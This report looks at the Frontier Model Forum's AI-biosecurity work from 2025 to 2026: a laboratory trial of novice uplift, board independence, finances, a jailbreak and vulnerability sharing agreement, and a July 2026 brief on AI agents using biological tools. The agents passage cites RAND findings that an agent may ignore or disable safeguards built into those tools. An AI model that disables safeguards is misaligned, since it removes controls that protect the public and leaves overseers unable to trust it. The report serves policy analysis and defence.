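*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that inexperience gives little protection against misuse in any case, because the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised the researchers, but very few people in either group mastered all three core tasks in eight weeks.

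### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of the trial's focus on novices argue that the help models give experts matters more. Experts know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial shows clear gains for novices, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence scientist.

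The case for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts, and that an expert may already be able to do what a model would teach. Novices are also easier to study, because a researcher can divide 153 beginners into two similar groups. Experts are harder to match because their experience varies more, from a new graduate to a professor with 20 years in virology. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, allow AI for only one, and compare the results.

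The trial is still informative despite both arguments, but its result applies only to beginners. In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors agreed that it directly addressed only one threat model and called for pilot studies of experts to begin immediately.

### The need for a repeat

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Participants got access to the last model added, Claude Opus 4.1, on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended. The result is therefore a baseline for mid-2025 and gives little indication of how much the models of December 2026 would help.

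Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, and the METR post recommends running one about every six months. No repeat appears to have been published yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still working with the 2025 data and described further trials as still to come. According to the post, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, but companies could share the expense.

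*Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from September that technology firms were scrambling to reduce the danger. A Google DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The remark is a reason for concern about dual-use knowledge, but it is not a new measurement of uplift.

### How independent the trial was

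When it announced the trial, the Frontier Model Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review all results and decide whether and when to publish them. Hong and colleagues describe an advisory board that advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. They disclose that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, and they name ten members, including Meserole.

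The two documents very probably describe the same board, although neither confirms it. The expertise and duties match, and Hong and colleagues mention no other body that reviewed the results for release. If so, the board was not independent in the ordinary sense, because two of its ten members represented organisations that had paid for the trial, and one of those organisations belongs to the companies whose models were being tested.

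The finding also suited those companies, since it suggested that their models gave novices little practical help. But there is no sign that the funders influenced it. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They registered their main question before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and they published their code. They lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial, but they disclosed the change and made it before they learned the group assignments.

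These precautions protect the findings better than the choice of research question. The Forum had a say in the design of a trial of novices, the group on which its members' thresholds agree. There is still no comparable laboratory trial of experts.

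## Staff, information sharing and a wider scope, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025 the Forum was managing research grants, running five workstreams and passing confidential information between its members. It advertised two jobs to help with this work, and the notices give some idea of the staff under executive director Chris Meserole. He still held that post in June 2026, when he testified to a House subcommittee on *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

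### Two jobs below the executive director

The more senior job was Director of Programs, which was open to applications until 10 December 2025. According to the Forum's *Director of Programs* notice, the director oversees every workstream, manages the research staff, and takes papers through several rounds of review by experts inside and outside the member firms.

The AI Biosecurity Manager works with the director and covers chemical as well as biological risks. The manager organises workshops, drafts papers, and deals with government testing institutes in the US and Britain, gene-synthesis companies, outside evaluators, and the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a partner. The manager also coordinates any discussion of biology that draws on the members' confidential information. The Forum preferred candidates with advanced training in AI, biology or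 chemistry but did not require it.

The closing date on this notice is 15 January 2025. That must be a mistake, probably for 2026, because the notice refers to an agreement the members signed in March 2025.

Neither job notice shows whether anyone was hired. The Forum's 2026 briefs on information sharing and on AI agents name no individual authors, and neither the job notices nor the annual report mentions a managing director. These documents don't show who runs the AI-bio workstream from day to day.

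### Revenue and staff numbers

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The share of spending that went to programmes appears to have risen from 55% to 61%, while the share for administration fell from 42% to 35%.

The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, shows that members paid $2 million in dues. The Forum spent just over $1 million, so it kept almost half its income. It spent more on lawyers ($202,278) than on salaries for staff below the executive director ($80,833).

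The dues appear to be a flat $500,000 a year per firm, which would explain the $2 million with four founders and the $3 million with six members. Unpaid bills at the end of June 2024 also came to exactly $500,000.

The return lists one employee, but that figure covers calendar year 2023, and the first staff member below Meserole started in March 2024. The salaries the Forum paid from then until June would cover perhaps two or three people. Revenue rose by half the following year, so the staff may have grown since.

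If the Forum spent all of its 2025 revenue, about $1.8 million went to programmes. That is slightly less than the laboratory trial of novices cost, and it had to cover every workstream and information sharing between members.

A staff of this size can organise meetings and edit papers, but it could hardly test the members' models or check their results independently. The workstream therefore depends on specialists employed by the member firms. Their advice is valuable because they know about unreleased models and about safeguards that outsiders never see. But their employers decide how much of this they may disclose, and the same specialists comment on the Forum's drafts. Outside experts can challenge what they are told, but they often can't see the evidence behind it.

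### The information-sharing agreement

All six member firms signed the agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets, so the Forum spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers defining what the firms could share and setting up legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried a simpler arrangement, in which it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

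The agreement covers three kinds of information. The Forum gives few details about biology, so the examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Category | What it covers | How biology might come in |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model or let someone bypass its safeguards | A jailbreak that gets past a filter for dangerous biological questions |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Signs that a group is trying to steal a model with strong biological skills |
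| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test result showing that a new model can help with a step towards a biological weapon |

Only the third category explicitly covers biological threats, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. But the first may matter just as much, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

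A firm may use the information it receives only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses that include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and creating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. For example, a firm could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to strengthen its own filters, but not to make its chatbot more popular.

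The agreement also gave the six members a legal way to share test details too sensitive for the AI-bio workstream's papers. The Forum's reporting tiers, published ten days earlier, reserved these details for trusted experts.

The Forum's definition of threats covers attacks on models, but it is less clear whether the agreement applies to a customer who misuses a model without breaking into it or tricking it. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic had disclosed by October 2026, including one involving a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a banned user can try another company's model, so a warning to the other developers could be useful. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic told the other members about these cases.

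### What the firms have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public documents about the agreement: the announcement, a progress update of 16 February 2026 and a brief of 12 May 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, which are questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful ends. This material covers biology and cyberattacks, and includes sets of test questions and documents on emerging practice for how models should respond.

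For biology, this is probably the most important result of the agreement. Developers have to decide how much help to give a microbiologist whose question could also come from an attacker. If the six firms now draw that line in roughly the same place, the Forum has changed practice in a way that its public briefs do not show. But it hasn't published the documents or stated whether any firm adopted them. In February it said it aimed to share more about them later in the year. By the end of July, its publications list included no paper devoted to them. Some of the Forum's material may never appear there, because it plans to share the most sensitive items privately with selected organisations.

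The May brief went a little further, stating that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples, and neither document includes a count of what the firms shared. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had described the agreement's implementation and use as "unclear" in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The two later documents partly address this by describing the kinds of material exchanged, but the Forum is their only source.

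As of May, the exchange was still a pilot among the six members. The Forum wanted to bring in other frontier developers. It was also still exploring how to share information with governments, which had been part of its founders' aim in July 2023.

The May brief also distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event, often because the law requires it. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum wants to keep the two separate because companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem might oblige them to report it to a regulator as well. The concern is reasonable, especially for early warning signs that may turn out to be false alarms. The separation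 also suits the members, since information shared through the exchange does not reach regulators unless another rule requires it.

### AI agents and biological tools, July 2026

The Forum published no brief devoted to AI-bio for a year after July 2025, though a 7 July 2026 paper on testing models in several languages dealt partly with biology. The vacancies may have slowed the work, or the workstream may have put more effort into private documents.

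On 31 July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on a subject it had set aside the year before. In it, the Forum argues that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools can create risks that don't appear when developers test either one alone. An AI agent is a system that can plan a task, use other software and carry out many steps without being told how to do each one.

One danger is that agents could lower the barriers to entry. An agent could do this without making a scientific discovery, by choosing a suitable tool, preparing the input and explaining the output to someone who could not have used the tool unaided. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already perform the first steps of selecting and operating several tools. Agents might also use published papers and open-source software to reproduce the functions of a tool that its makers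 had restricted.

Agents could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people do things they could not do before. An agent might search far more designs than a human team could, or combine several tools into one process. The brief offers less evidence for this than for the claim that agents lower barriers, and mostly describes what such systems "may" or "could" do.

The Forum recommends that developers test agents and tools together, including whether an agent can rebuild an ability that someone deliberately removed. It also recommends monitoring what an agent does with its tools and code as well as what the user types, because a harmful project might look harmless in any single message. For riskier work, it suggests logging, extra authorisation and human review. It cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into the biological tools will not be enough on their own,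 because an agent may ignore or disable them.

The threshold that the Forum identified in 2025 and the trial it helped to fund both concerned people with little scientific training. The workstream's new brief also covers trained scientists, states, and AI systems that carry out biological work with little human involvement. This partly addresses the objection that the Forum had focused too heavily on novices.

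The recommendations are still general. The Frontier Model Forum proposes no threshold for how much a model helps experts and no specific test of an agent using biological tools, and it leaves better evaluation methods to future work. It says only that "some" developers are well placed to evaluate these combinations, which doesn't commit any of its members to doing so.

### Whether voluntary coordination is enough

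The clearest outside evidence on common practice comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, found biological evaluations hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, the members' thresholds use different baselines, so two developers could report the same gain for models that add different amounts of danger.

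GovAI also found that developers give less consistent attention to models they release through trusted access programmes, which let selected users do more than the public can. The Forum recommended trusted access in July to support defensive research. GovAI wants developers to test the risks of that access separately, report uplift in a standard format and state in advance what response will follow if a model crosses each threshold.

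These findings cover all companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, not only the Forum's members. They are still evidence that the workstream has not produced common practice. The Forum had published its first classification of biological tests nearly two years earlier and its proposal for reporting the results 19 months earlier. Its members define the danger in similar ways and may have more in common in private, but outsiders still cannot compare their measurements.

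Raj Panjabi, a former senior biosecurity official in the Biden White House, makes a broader argument against relying on companies' discretion. In 2023 he had to decide whether to tell the president that night about two human cases of bird flu in a Cambodian village. His team had agreed beforehand on a trigger, which was sustained transmission between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting. Without an agreed trigger, he argues, officials may overlook a real emergency or treat a minor event as one.

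Panjabi thinks AI lacks equivalent triggers. On 6 October 2026, three days before his article, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. It largely leaves companies to decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes watching for three things instead:

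- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert. To find this out, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous genetic sequence designed by AI, or runs it through an automated laboratory. He wants biological design tools to mark their output so that investigators can trace it.
- AI substantially reduces the practical experience that dangerous work requires. He wants more screening by DNA suppliers and by laboratories that customers operate remotely.

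His actions fit the triggers less neatly than in the bird flu case. Independent testing and traceable designs are better read as the monitoring needed to notice that a trigger has been met, so they have to be in place beforehand. He is less specific about what should happen to a model afterwards. His first and third triggers still closely resemble the Forum's threshold for helping non-experts. The Forum's members have agreed on roughly what to look for, but each measures it and chooses its own response.

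The Forum's best reply is that developers share their most useful information when they trust the recipients, and that compulsory rules written too early could discourage this. In its May brief, the Forum warned that broad reporting rules would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones and that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently. It can also point to the shared system it released in late 2026 for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has published no equivalent for biology, where testers cannot safely try out a harmful answer to see whether it works.

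Some members also support compulsory rules for other companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI were among more than 50 people who urged Congress to require safeguards for synthetic DNA and RNA, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*. Such a law would protect against misuse of any AI model, including models from developers outside the Forum. But it would apply to the companies that make genetic material and leave AI developers free to choose their own tests. Panjabi noted in October that a Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

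Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight for the new standards body they are planning, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies now hope to launch the body by early 2027 and have not yet said what enforcement powers it would have.
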